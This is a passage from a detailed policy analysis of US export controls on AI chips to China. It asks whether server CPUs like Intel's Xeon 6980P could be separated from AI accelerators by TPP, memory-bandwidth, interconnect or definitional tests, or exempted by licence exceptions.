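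However, Intel would still have to notify BIS under NAC of each 6980P it sells to China. To remove that requirement, BIS would have to raise the limits in paragraph b as well, and chipmakers could then design accelerators to fit under the new limits. Nvidia designed the H20, a GPU for the Chinese market, to fit under the existing ones, with a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400. If BIS exempted all chips with a TPP below 7,000 and a density below 3.5, Nvidia could sell China a chip almost three times as fast as the H20, as long as the chip used about 2,000 square millimetres of silicon.

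A single rise would not solve the problem for long either. Diamond Rapids would have a TPP of 13,422 at 3.2 GHz, and a 512-core version at the same speed would have 26,844, well above the H200's. The density test may also stop separating CPUs from accelerators, because Diamond Rapids would reach a density of 5.92 if its logic dies totalled 2,267 square millimetres or less.

### Limits that move

With a moving limit, BIS would not have to choose a new number whenever chips improve. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the policy as selling China America's fourth-best chips, which amounts to an informal limit that rises with the best chip.

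When BIS introduced the 4,800 limit, it was about 30 per cent of the H100's TPP. If BIS had kept the limit at 30 per cent of the fastest Nvidia chip's TPP, it would have risen to about 17,000 with the B300 and 42,000 with Rubin. A limit of 17,000 would exempt Diamond Rapids, but unless BIS kept a density test, it would also exempt the H100 and H200. Exempting those two chips would conflict with the aim of keeping as large a lead as possible.

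In the summer of 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed a different approach, a "rolling technical threshold" that would let American companies sell China chips only slightly better than those China could make in volume. He also wanted to limit China's total AI computing power to a tenth of America's.

Moolenaar's limit could help CPUs, because China's LX2 CPU has a TPP of 7,680, more than any Xeon on sale reaches at its ordinary all-core turbo. But officials would have to decide whether a chip known mainly from one supercomputer counts as made in volume. They would also need good information about Chinese factories. A June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would require an assessment of Chinese AI chips that covers their processing power, bandwidth, cost and manufacturing yields.

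Congress has so far preferred fixed limits. Even Moolenaar's September 2025 amendment called for denying licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more (House Rules Committee, 2025).

### How likely is a rise?

There is perhaps a one in ten chance that BIS will raise the 4,800 limit mainly because of CPUs by the end of 2028. BIS can help CPU makers in narrower ways, and Congress is mostly pressing for tighter controls. CPU makers have also shown little public sign of wanting a change. Intel does not appear to treat its largest Xeons as controlled AI chips, so BIS probably receives few licence applications for them. BIS is somewhat more likely to raise the limit for other reasons, such as a trade agreement with China, but the January rule suggests that the government would change its licensing policy first.

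If a CPU maker raises the question in comments on the November 2026 rule, that could be an early sign. A change in Intel's classifications would be a stronger one. If Intel moved the 6980P to a ".z" paragraph, it would be accepting that the chip is controlled, and its customers and distributors would soon be affected. BIS could also publish a standard clock speed for CPUs, which would imply that it thinks 3A090 covers them. If Intel plans a special Diamond Rapids model for China with fewer cores or a slower AMX, that would suggest the company doesn't expect the limits to rise.

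## Would memory and interconnect criteria separate CPUs from AI accelerators?

A limit on memory bandwidth could separate server CPUs from the newest AI accelerators, but a limit on interconnect bandwidth could not. The memory limit would have to be at least 2,000 GB/s, because the newest CPUs can already reach about 1,640 GB/s. A limit that high would miss some older accelerators that BIS controls today, so BIS would also have to keep its performance density test.

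### Why memory limits the speed of text generation

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it produces them one at a time. For each token, the processor multiplies by all or most of the model's weights. The weights of a large model don't fit in the small, fast memory inside the chip, so the processor has to read them from main memory again at every step. For one user, the highest possible speed is therefore:

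**Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights**

A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The Xeon 6980P has 12 memory channels, each 8 bytes wide, and the fastest memory it supports makes 8,800 million transfers per second (MT/s):

12 × 8 × 8.8 billion = 845 GB/s

Nvidia lists 4,000 GB/s for the H20, the GPU it designed for the Chinese market.

| | Xeon 6980P | Nvidia H20 |
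|---|---|---|
| TPP | 6,711 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth | 845 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Tokens per second that memory allows, one user | 12 | 57 |
| Tokens per second that arithmetic allows | about 5,990 | about 2,110 |

The last row assumes two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations per token. At 12 tokens per second, the Xeon uses about 0.2 per cent of its peak arithmetic throughput. Its TPP is 2.8 times the H20's, but the H20 can generate text for one user 4.7 times as fast.

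Serving many users at once helps the Xeon, because a processor can read each weight once and use it for all of them. The Xeon would overtake the H20 at about 175 users if the weights were the only data to read, but the processor also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation. If each record takes up 1 GB, the H20's 96 GB of memory can hold the weights and the records of 26 users, and it could produce up to 1,083 tokens per second in total. The Xeon has room for many more users, but its total could not exceed 845 tokens per second, since each token would require reading at least 1 GB.

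Some recent models suit CPUs better because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. At 8 bits per weight, the Xeon could generate at most 23 tokens per second for one user. A single server can hold the whole model in ordinary memory, while at least seven H20s would be needed to hold it in theirs. Bandwidth alone therefore understates what a CPU can do with such models, because it leaves out memory capacity.

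Arithmetic speed matters much more when a model processes a prompt, because the processor can work on all the tokens together and read the weights once for hundreds or thousands of them. At peak speed, the Xeon would need 0.17 seconds for a 1,000-token prompt and the H20 would need 0.47 seconds. Training also processes many tokens together. Verdict (2025) reported that the H20 doesn't match Nvidia's best chips for training but is suitable for inference (running a trained model).

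The better measure therefore depends on what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to prevent. In 2023, BIS justified its new limits mainly by the need to control chips for training. TPP is a reasonable measure for that purpose but a poor one for inference.

### How CPU servers perform in practice

In Intel's comparison of its own servers with AMD's, the 6980P was 1.2 to 1.38 times as fast as the EPYC 9965, which fits this account. The EPYC also has 12 memory channels, which give it 576 GB/s of bandwidth with memory running at 6,000 MT/s. The 6980P has up to 1.47 times as much. Its measured speed advantage is close to that ratio and far below the 5.3-fold gap in TPP. Since Intel compared only CPUs, the test doesn't show how far either chip falls behind a GPU.

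Intel argues that memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic for many AI tasks, according to HotHardware's *Intel Says Memory Bandwidth Drives AI Performance More Than Compute*. The company was promoting faster memory for its Xeons, but the argument is sound. Raising memory speed from 6,400 to 8,000 MT/s gives 25 per cent more bandwidth and could speed up text generation by a similar amount without changing the chip's TPP.

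Cloud companies use CPUs for AI. According to CSET's *A Growing Yard*, Alibaba Cloud has advertised fifth-generation Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company Naver has replaced Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for some applications. To CSET's knowledge, companies use CPUs mainly for inference and not to train new models. These examples show that CPUs can be good enough for some AI work, but not that they match GPUs on large models.

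### The interconnect limit of October 2022

Under the first version of ECCN 3A090, a chip was controlled only if it reached both the 4,800 limit and an interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted bandwidth in both directions across all inputs and outputs, except links to volatile memory (ordinary working memory). It also counted chips that were "programmable" to reach that rate, so a maker could not avoid the control by lowering bandwidth with a software setting that the buyer could reverse.

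The A100's NVLink connections, which join it to other GPUs, carry exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which has the same arithmetic speed but NVLink connections that carry 400 GB/s. CSET notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the interconnect parameter, around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. The BIS announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing* (2023), cited public comments, recent technical developments and the agency's analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. In the rule itself, BIS confusingly told a commenter that it was keeping the parameter, but the new paragraphs a and b have no interconnect test.

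The old test would not have excluded large CPUs. A server CPU has many fast links because it connects the server's network cards, storage drives and accelerators. The 6980P has 96 lanes of fifth-generation PCIe, the standard connection for such devices, and each lane carries about 4 GB/s in each direction. It also has six links to a second CPU, each of which carries about 72 GB/s in each direction if it is 24 lanes wide.

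One direction: 96 × 4 + 6 × 72 = 816 GB/s

Both directions: 1,632 GB/s

The table gives the same calculation for other chips, using the raw speeds of their links.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links, one direction (GB/s) | Links, both directions (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 8592+ | 358 | 560 | 1,120 |
| Xeon 6980P | 845 | 816 | 1,632 |
| EPYC 9965 | 576 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Nvidia A100 (40 GB) | 1,555 | 332 | 664 |
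| Nvidia H20 | 4,000 | 514 | 1,028 |

All three CPUs exceed 600 GB/s in both directions, and the two Xeons have faster links than the H20. At its all-core turbo frequency, the 6980P would have met both parts of the 2022 test, while the A800, at 464 GB/s including PCIe, met only one. An interconnect limit would therefore be more likely to cover a large Xeon than some of the accelerators it is meant to restrict.

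If BIS counted only links between processors, the 6980P would have 864 GB/s and the H20 900 GB/s, which is too small a difference for a useful limit.

### The memory control of December 2024

Two years after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added paragraph c, which controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of processors. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that faster processors need faster memory to use their full capabilities, which is much the same point as the calculation above. BIS also wrote that Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM.

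The memory test divides bandwidth by the area of the memory stack or package, and the limit is 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Micron's *A perspective shift from computation to cognition* gives more than 1,200 GB/s for one stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory. If the stack covers about 120 square millimetres, its density is about 10 GB/s per square millimetre. A chip of DDR5, the usual server memory, might transfer 12.8 GB/s on 100 square millimetres, or 0.13 GB/s per square millimetre. These densities are so far apart that a product is unlikely to cross the limit by accident.

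This control applies to memory sold separately. Paragraph c does not cover a CPU with HBM inside its package, and the memory does not affect the CPU's TPP. The control matters more to Chinese companies that want to put imported HBM in their own CPUs.

BIS could apply a simple test and control only processors that use HBM. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* says that all leading accelerators for generative AI use HBM, while DDR memory is cheap and dense but lacks bandwidth. Few CPUs use HBM, so the test would exempt nearly all of them, but it would also exempt any accelerator that uses another kind of memory.

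### The April 2025 letters

The H20 stayed under the TPP limits despite its large memory bandwidth. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send the chip to China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that customers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer.

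Intel told its Chinese customers about much lower thresholds. According to The Sun's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, which cites the *Financial Times*, a chip would need a licence if it had any of the following:

- total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a total of 1,700 GB/s or more for both

TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* names Intel's Gaudi accelerators as the products affected and doesn't mention Xeons. But whether a Xeon exceeds the thresholds depends on whether its link bandwidth is counted in one direction or both. In one direction, the Xeon 6980P has 816 GB/s of link bandwidth, which brings its total with 845 GB/s of memory bandwidth to 1,661 GB/s and keeps it narrowly under all three thresholds. If both directions count, its links alone exceed the 1,100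 GB/s threshold, as do those of the older 8592+, at 1,120 GB/s.

Intel would have had a serious problem if BIS had meant to cover widely sold server CPUs. Either the thresholds counted bandwidth in only one direction, or the letter was limited to AI processors. It is unclear from the reports which is correct.

The next CPUs exceed the memory threshold however one counts the links. HotHardware expected both AMD's Venice and Intel's Diamond Rapids to have 16 memory channels and support 12,800 MT/s:

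16 × 8 × 12.8 billion = 1,638 GB/s

Venice has no matrix engine, and its TPP is only 1,337 at its base clock. A rule meant to cover chips like the H20 would therefore also cover a general-purpose CPU that the current TPP limits don't. The rule's logic partly justifies this, because Venice could generate up to 23 tokens per second with the 70-billion-weight model, nearly twice as many as the 6980P.

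Counting a whole circuit board as one integrated circuit would make the problem worse. CSET says that an "integrated circuit" in the export regulations can include several packages bonded to one board, and that their combined performance counts. Two 6980Ps would then have 1,690 GB/s of memory bandwidth, enough to exceed the first threshold. But server CPUs usually sit in removable sockets, so this reading probably does not apply to them.

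The government soon changed its mind about the H20, and by late July it had signalled that it might allow sales to China as part of a trade truce, according to Fortune (2025). But the same three thresholds appear in the Senate Banking Committee's text of the GAIN AI Act and in the AI OVERWATCH Act. A chip with a digital processing unit has to reach only one of them to be covered, whatever its TPP. The GAIN AI Act's exemption for chips not meant for data centres would not have exempted Venice.

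### The chip tariff of January 2026

The government used a more precise test for the 25 per cent tariff it introduced alongside the new licensing policy for the H200. Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) lists two bands, and the tariff applies to a product only if its TPP and memory bandwidth both fall within the same band.

| Band | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Around the H200 | more than 14,000, less than 17,500 | more than 4,500, less than 5,000 |
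| Around the MI325X | more than 20,800, less than 21,100 | more than 5,800, less than 6,200 |

A test that combines TPP with memory bandwidth can exclude CPUs, since no current or announced Xeon comes close to meeting both criteria. Diamond Rapids would reach a TPP of 14,000 at about 3.34 GHz, but its memory bandwidth would be little more than a third of the minimum for that TPP band.

The bands would make poor export limits because each has a maximum as well as a minimum. Nvidia's H20 is too slow to fall within them, and its B300 is too fast. That doesn't matter for a tariff on two particular products.

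BIS would have little trouble collecting the data for a combined test. Exporters that apply under the January licensing policy must already certify a chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package DRAM capacity.

### CPUs with high-bandwidth memory

A few CPUs contain HBM, so its presence does not cleanly separate CPUs from AI accelerators. Intel's Xeon Max, a variant of its fourth-generation Xeon for scientific computing, has four stacks of HBM with a total theoretical bandwidth of 1,638 GB/s. Its eight channels of DDR5 bring the total to 1,946 GB/s. The top model has 56 cores and a TPP of about 2,386 at an all-core turbo of 2.6 GHz, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its dies are so large that its performance density is well below 3.2. It is therefore outside 3A090, although it exceeds the April 2025 memory threshold by 39 per cent.

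Xeon Max is closer to an accelerator in practice too. Its 64 GB of HBM can hold 70 billion weights at 4 bits each, but not at 8. At 4 bits, the HBM would allow up to 47 tokens per second for one user, compared with 114 on an H20.

Fujitsu's A64FX, the Arm CPU in the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, also has four memory stacks, but they are an older generation and provide 1,024 GB/s in total. It has no matrix engine. If its 48 cores each perform 128 8-bit MACs per cycle, its TPP is only about 216 at 2.2 GHz. It would not need a licence under any of the tests tried so far.

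A successor with newer memory might exceed the bandwidth threshold. Micron lists a bandwidth of more than 2,800 GB/s for a single stack of HBM4, twice the April 2025 threshold. A bandwidth limit would therefore class any CPU that used even one such stack at full speed with accelerators. Some designers want both HBM and matrix engines in a CPU, as China's LX2 shows. BIS might reasonably decide to control such CPUs, since they have the memory that AI work needs and few ordinary businesses buy them.

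### Where a bandwidth limit would have to sit

The table lists chips in order of maximum memory bandwidth. The Xeon TPP figures use the all-core turbo frequency, except the one for Diamond Rapids, which uses an assumed 3.2 GHz.

| Chip | Type | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P | CPU | 845 | 6,711 |
| Nvidia L40S | GPU | 864 | 5,864 |
| Nvidia A100 (40 GB) | GPU | 1,555 | 4,992 |
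| AMD Venice, 256 cores | CPU | 1,638 | 1,337 (base clock) |
| Intel Diamond Rapids, 256 cores | CPU | 1,638 (expected) | 13,422 |
| Xeon Max, 56 cores | CPU | 1,946 | 2,386 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | GPU | 2,039 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H100 | GPU | 3,350 | 15,824 |
| Nvidia H20 | GPU | 4,000 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia B300 | GPU | 8,000 | about 56,000 |

A limit of 2,000 GB/s would exempt every CPU in the table and cover the faster A100, but it is only 3 per cent above Xeon Max and 22 per cent above Venice. CPUs would take longer to reach a limit of 3,000 GB/s, which would still cover the H100 and H20 but miss both versions of the A100.

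Even a threshold of 3,000 GB/s might not separate CPUs from AI accelerators for long. Intel's top Xeon had 307 GB/s in January 2023, so Diamond Rapids will bring a 5.3-fold increase in less than five years, or roughly 40 per cent a year. TPP has grown by 24 per cent a year, over a shorter period. If bandwidth kept growing by 40 per cent a year, Xeons would reach 3,000 GB/s in about 2029. It could take longer, because much of the increase comes from doubling the number of memory channels, which makes motherboards larger and more expensive.

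How BIS combined the bandwidth and TPP limits would matter as much as where it set the bandwidth limit. Under the April letters and the two bills, high bandwidth is an additional reason to control a chip. That approach would cover the H20 but release no CPUs, since the 6980P would still exceed the TPP limit. To release CPUs, BIS would have to control only chips with both high bandwidth and a high TPP. That rule would also release the L40S, a data-centre GPU with almost the same memory bandwidth as the 6980P and a slightly lower TPP.

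Performance density can separate the L40S, at about 9.6, from the 6980P, which is probably at about 3. If BIS kept the 5.92 density test in paragraph a but replaced the separate TPP limit of 4,800 with a memory bandwidth limit of 3,000 GB/s, the paragraph would still cover the A100 and L40S because of their density. It would also cover the H20 because of its bandwidth, but it would no longer cover the 6980P.

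This is the best arrangement of the existing measures, but it has two weaknesses for CPUs. BIS would have to revise paragraph b as well, or slower Xeons with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 would still need notices or licences. Diamond Rapids could also fall under paragraph a again if its logic dies are small enough for it to meet the density test.

### How designers could work around it

CPU makers could avoid a bandwidth limit fairly easily. If the limit were 1,400 GB/s, Intel or AMD could sell a version of a 16-channel CPU in China that accepts memory no faster than 10,900 MT/s. Its bandwidth would be 1,395 GB/s, and many customers would hardly notice the difference. CSET expects American companies to respond to the current limits in a similar way, by disabling matrix extensions. BIS would need to require the change to be permanent, because a server firmware setting might be reversible.

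Accelerator makers could use the same method, as Nvidia did with the A800. Under the combined test above, a GPU with 2,000 square millimetres of logic could have a density of 5.9, a TPP of 11,800 and a bandwidth of 2,990 GB/s without coming under paragraph a. That is 2.4 times the TPP of an A100 and almost 1.5 times the bandwidth of the faster A100 version. The chip would be expensive to make, but Chinese buyers with few alternatives might still want it.

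Another option is to use less DRAM bandwidth. Intel has announced that its Crescent Island GPU will use LPDDR5X, a memory common in laptops and phones, instead of HBM. The American company Groq went further with its first AI processor, which keeps model weights in fast memory on the chip and has no external DRAM, so its total DRAM bandwidth is zero. Each chip can hold only a small part of a large model, so customers need hundreds of them to run one, but they can generate text very quickly. A memory limit alone would miss these chips, which is another reason to keep the density test.

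Buyers could also spread a model over more processors, since each one adds bandwidth. BIS anticipated this problem with HBM, and chose bandwidth per square millimetre so that makers couldn't avoid the control by using a larger number of smaller stacks. It could apply the same idea to processors by dividing memory bandwidth by the area of their logic dies:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth per square millimetre of logic (GB/s) |
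|---|---|
| Xeon 8592+ | 0.2 |
| Xeon 6980P | about 0.4 |
| Xeon Max | about 1.2 |
| Nvidia L40S | 1.4 |
| Nvidia A100 (40 GB) | 1.9 |
| Nvidia H100 | 4.1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.9 |

This measure puts every GPU in the table above every CPU, which neither TPP nor bandwidth does by itself. A limit of 1.6 would cover the A100 and everything below it in the table, and the performance density test would cover the L40S. The limit would probably also cover small CPUs with HBM, such as the A64FX. As with performance density, a maker could not get a GPU under the limit by splitting it into smaller chips. The maker would have to add silicon that did no useful work or reduce memory bandwidth, and either would make the chip less attractive for AI.

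## Could general-purpose processors be exempted?

BIS could exempt general-purpose processors by adding another note to ECCN 3A090. The note would be hard to write because a CPU can contain enough matrix hardware to rival an AI accelerator, and some accelerators contain CPU cores. The US chip industry has proposed a different exemption, based on how companies sell a chip rather than what it is. CPU makers could also avoid needing an exemption by selling versions in China with the matrix engine disabled.

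### The industry's proposal

When the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote entry 3A090 in October 2023, it asked for comments on how to limit it to chips that raise concerns for training large AI systems. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue, replied in January 2024.

SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2024) proposed a "mass market exclusion" for chips that the government cannot effectively control "because of the way they are sold". It suggested copying the General Software Note, an existing passage in the export regulations that covers widely sold software. Applied to chips, the test would have two parts:

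- Retailers sell the chip from stock, without restriction, over the counter or by mail, internet or telephone.
- Buyers can install it without substantial help from the supplier.

The proposal doesn't mention CPUs. SIA's members include Nvidia as well as Intel and AMD, which may be why SIA asked for an exclusion open to any kind of chip.

BIS apparently never answered the proposal directly. In April 2024 it issued a rule of corrections and clarifications that it said answered questions from industry. One clarification concerned notices for computers containing chips eligible for License Exception NAC. But the text of 3A090 that BIS printed in February 2025 has no mass-market exclusion.

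Intel, AMD and Arm do not appear to have filed their own public comments asking for a CPU exemption. In its comments on the foundry rule, SIA (2025) asked for relief for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, such a chip would have less than 100 square millimetres of silicon, so the relief would not help large server CPUs.

A mass-market exclusion would suit Intel, which already lists its 128-core Xeon 6980P as a mass-market encryption product. The regulations define that category with a retail test very similar to the exclusion's.

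However, the exclusion would also exempt some of the chips BIS most wants to control. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, has a TPP of about 5,285, and shops sell it to the general public. BIS could limit the exclusion to chips that are not accelerators, but it would then have to define how an accelerator differs from a CPU.

### What counts as a CPU?

The Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act would exclude microprocessors such as CPUs, unless they are GPUs or similar products. The exclusion would cover a Xeon, but several other chips are harder to classify.

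CSET lists Tesla's D1 among CPUs, and each of the chip's 354 cores can run its own program. But Tesla built it to train neural networks, and its peak of 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of 5,792. The cores lack virtual memory, which standard operating systems use to keep programs apart, and the chip depends on separate host computers.

Tachyum promotes its Prodigy as a "universal processor" that can replace both CPUs and GPUs. According to CSET, every core includes a large matrix processor.

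**AMD's MI300A** combines 24 ordinary CPU cores with a large GPU in one package and can run a server by itself. Its TPP is about 15,700, and the CPU cores could supply at most about 180 of that.

A 64-core CPU with AMX has a TPP of 2,097 at 2.0 GHz. If Intel made the matrix engines eight times as fast, the TPP would be 16,777, more than an H100's. The chip would still run Windows or Linux like any other CPU.

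The Senate's wording would probably exempt Prodigy and the oversized CPU, and lawyers could argue either way about the D1 and the MI300A. A stricter note could say that paragraphs a and b do not apply to a chip that meets all of these conditions:

1. It can start and run a standard, unmodified operating system without another processor.
2. Its matrix engines, GPU and other special units together have no more than ten times the TPP of its ordinary vector units.
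3. Its memory bandwidth is below 1.6 GB/s per square millimetre of logic, the level that separated CPUs from most GPUs in the earlier comparison.

The second condition leaves some room above today's CPUs, because AMX has eight times the TPP of the vector units in the same core. A full-speed version of AMD's planned ACE would have the same ratio. The MI300A's ratio is more than 80, and the oversized CPU's is 64.

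The D1 shows why the ratio isn't enough by itself. Tesla gives the chip's 32-bit speed as 22.6 trillion operations per second, which is a TPP of 723. Its full TPP is eight times that, the same ratio as a Xeon's, but the D1 fails the operating system test.

| Chip | Exempt under the Senate's wording? | Exempt under the three conditions? | Exempt as a mass-market product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P | Yes | Yes | Probably |
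| Tachyum Prodigy | Probably | Depends on its matrix units | Only once retailers sell it |
| Tesla D1 | Unclear | No | No |
| AMD MI300A | Unclear | No | No |
| 64-core CPU with eightfold AMX | Probably | No | Yes, if retailers sell it |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | No | No | Yes |

A designer could still meet the three conditions with a high TPP by using more cores. A CPU with 512 ordinary AMX cores would also score 16,777 at 2.0 GHz, and its ratio would be only eight. The memory condition limits such a chip's usefulness for generating text much more than its usefulness for training. BIS could add a maximum TPP for exempt CPUs, but it would then have to keep raising it.

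BIS has excluded some products based on their function. In 2023 it wrote that it had not meant the controls to cover telecommunications equipment, and that it does not classify machines such as DNA sequencers as computers. But it refused to exempt computers that contain a single controlled chip, because buyers could use them to get around the rules. A note exempting CPUs would have to address the same concern.

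BIS also asked in 2023 about exempting chips that buyers could not join together in large numbers. Its example was a group of up to 256 accelerators whose traffic with anything outside the group was limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Such a limit would suit CPUs badly, since a server with an ordinary 100-gigabit network card can send and receive 12.5 GB/s. SIA also warned that such mechanisms would put off foreign buyers, who might suspect the US government of monitoring them.

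### A wider licence exception

BIS could leave CPUs under 3A090 but let companies ship them with less paperwork. SIA suggested several changes to License Exception NAC that would do this. BIS could review a product and its buyer once, as it does for some encryption products, instead of requiring repeated notices. Or it could approve shipments in bulk and receive reports afterwards.

Under an exception for CPUs, the maker could submit a model for a single review. If BIS confirmed that it was a general-purpose processor, any company could then sell it to civilian buyers, reporting the quantities each year. Military buyers would remain excluded. BIS could approve the Xeon and refuse the MI300A without first writing a definition that covered every future chip.

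The main disadvantage is that officials would have a lot of discretion. If they approved an Intel CPU months before a similar one from AMD, Intel could win customers in the meantime. SIA asked BIS to speed up decisions on competing products for this reason.

This exception could save a lot of work. In 2023 BIS expected about 3,000 NAC notices a year, so 2,000 more for Xeons would increase the number by two-thirds. BIS estimated that the 3,000 notices would take exporters 950 hours a year, or 19 minutes each, not including the time officials spend reviewing them.

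The exception would have to cover paragraph a, because the 6980P scores above 4,800 at its ordinary all-core turbo. SIA asked only that NAC cover data-centre chips below 4,800 whose performance density is 5.92 or more. It said there was no logical reason to exclude them, although BIS had explained that buyers could combine many small, dense chips to match a restricted one. SIA's change would therefore help makers of small accelerators more than makers of large CPUs.

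### Leaving the rule unenforced

BIS could also do nothing and let companies keep selling large CPUs without licences, which would in effect exempt those CPUs until BIS objected. This may already be happening, since Intel does not appear to treat its largest Xeons as controlled AI chips.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months before formally withdrawing it. Morrison Foerster says that companies were meanwhile unsure whether parts of the rule that repeated earlier guidance still applied. CPU makers have no such public announcement to rely on.

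BIS's silence gives companies little protection if the policy changes. The government generally has five years to bring a civil case over an export violation, so a later administration could challenge sales that BIS now tolerates. In the November rule, BIS also made statements about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls some of these statements "contestable", and companies that had read the rules differently could now face questions about past conduct.

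Cautious companies would also lose sales to bolder ones. SIA complained in 2024 that unclear rules lead companies with similar products to follow different compliance policies, which distorts the market. BIS would solve most of this with a short public answer saying that 3A090 does not cover CPUs, although it would still need a definition for chips like the MI300A.

### What China would gain from an exemption

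CSET argues that an exemption would help Chinese AI companies by letting them buy more CPUs for inference and then move some of their accelerators from inference to training.

The second effect could be large in theory. It takes almost five Xeon 6980Ps to match one Nvidia H20 at generating text for one user, so a company that bought 100,000 of them for such work could free up about 21,000 H20s. The number would be smaller for work that needs more arithmetic, and the H20 is not especially good at training.

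But Chinese companies can already buy CPUs that the limits don't cover. AMD's EPYC 9965 has about two-thirds of the 6980P's memory bandwidth, and AMD's newer Venice should have nearly twice as much as the 6980P. Controlling Xeons therefore denies Chinese buyers only the extra speed that AMX provides, mainly for processing prompts and serving many users at once. An exemption would probably add little to China's inference capacity, although CSET's concern is valid in principle.

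It's also doubtful whether CPUs fit the purpose of the controls. BIS wrote in 2023 that it wanted to control "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations need but China does not make. China's own LX2 weakens the case for controlling CPUs, but only slightly until it is clear how many such chips China can make.

### What control would cost

CSET warns that controls on CPUs would reduce American companies' revenue and encourage Chinese customers to buy from Loongson, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head or Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon. Even customers who don't need the fastest Xeons might switch, fearing that the US government could restrict slower ones later.

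SIA makes a broader version of this argument. When the US government restricts only the most advanced products, Chinese suppliers gain a small market that may not justify the investment needed to compete. If it also restricts ordinary products, they gain a much larger market and can use the revenue to develop better chips.

China accounted for 27 per cent of Intel's revenue in 2023, according to CSET. In 2024 it accounted for 29 per cent of Intel's revenue, or about $15.5 billion, and 24 per cent of AMD's, or about $6.2 billion.

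These figures are much larger than the sales at risk, because they include laptop processors and other products far below the limits. Intel's data-centre and AI division had revenue of about $12.8 billion in 2024. If 29 per cent of that came from China, the division's Chinese sales were about $3.7 billion, and the largest Xeons made up only part of those sales. The amount at risk will grow as smaller models reach the limits.

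The Chinese government is also reducing these sales. Newspapers reported in March 2024 that it had introduced guidelines for government agencies to phase out computers with Intel and AMD processors. A month later they reported that officials had told the country's largest telecoms companies to replace foreign processors by 2027. Intel and AMD would probably lose some of these customers even with an exemption, though private companies have more freedom to choose their processors.

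Demand from AI agents could reduce the revenue that Intel and AMD would lose if CPUs were controlled. The model behind an agent usually runs on accelerators, but the agent also searches databases, operates web browsers and tests the code it writes, and CPUs do most of that work. If this work creates more demand for CPUs than Intel and AMD can meet, customers elsewhere could buy many of the chips that would have gone to China. That would protect the two companies' revenue while the shortage lasted, but Chinese CPU makers would still gain customers.

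### CPUs with the matrix engine disabled

CSET expects American companies to respond to controls by disabling matrix or vector extensions in CPUs for China. Nvidia has already made at least six GPUs to fit the export limits, and Intel has made Chinese versions of its Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 accelerators and its data-centre GPU.

Intel has also disabled part of a CPU, though not because of export rules. Its Alder Lake desktop processors, launched in 2021, had 512-bit vector units (AVX-512) in only some of their cores. Intel first turned these units off with microcode, internal software that it can update, but some owners kept them working with older motherboard firmware. Intel later disabled the units physically in new chips. BIS could reasonably require the physical method for an export version.

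A Xeon without AMX would rely on its vector units, which have one-eighth of the TPP.

| CPU at 3.2 GHz | TPP with AMX | TPP without AMX | Position without AMX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P, 128 cores | 6,711 | 839 | Outside |
| Diamond Rapids, 256 cores | 13,422 | 1,678 | Outside, unless its logic dies total 524 square millimetres or less |
| Possible 512-core version | 26,844 | 3,355 | Paragraph b if its logic dies total 2,097 square millimetres or less |

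Intel could also slow AMX down instead of disabling it. With AMX at a third of its normal speed, the 6980P would have a TPP of 2,237, just below the 2,400 limit, and its low performance density would keep it outside 3A090. Diamond Rapids would have to run AMX at about a sixth of its normal speed to get the same TPP, which is only a third more than its vector units provide.

Disabling AMX would remove much of the CPU's value for AI but affect most ordinary customers little. Web servers, databases and most of the programs that AI agents run rarely use AMX. Without it, the 6980P could still generate 12 tokens per second for one user of a 70-billion-weight model, because its vector units could handle about 750. But it would take at least 1.3 seconds to process a 1,000-token prompt, compared with 0.17 seconds at full AMX speed.

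This makes an exemption less urgent and, unlike a note, would not require BIS to define a CPU. It also serves BIS's aim more directly than Nvidia's A800 did, because that GPU kept its full arithmetic speed.

Versions with the matrix units disabled would still have drawbacks. Intel would have to stock and support separate models, and it would need to sell them to Chinese companies' data centres abroad as well as in China. Chinese customers could worry that the next rule would cover the slower chips too. A new model also wouldn't settle whether past exports of full-speed Xeons needed licences. By about 2030, the largest CPUs could also reach the limits with their vector units alone. An exemption would then matter more, because Intel can't disable those units without slowing much ordinary software.

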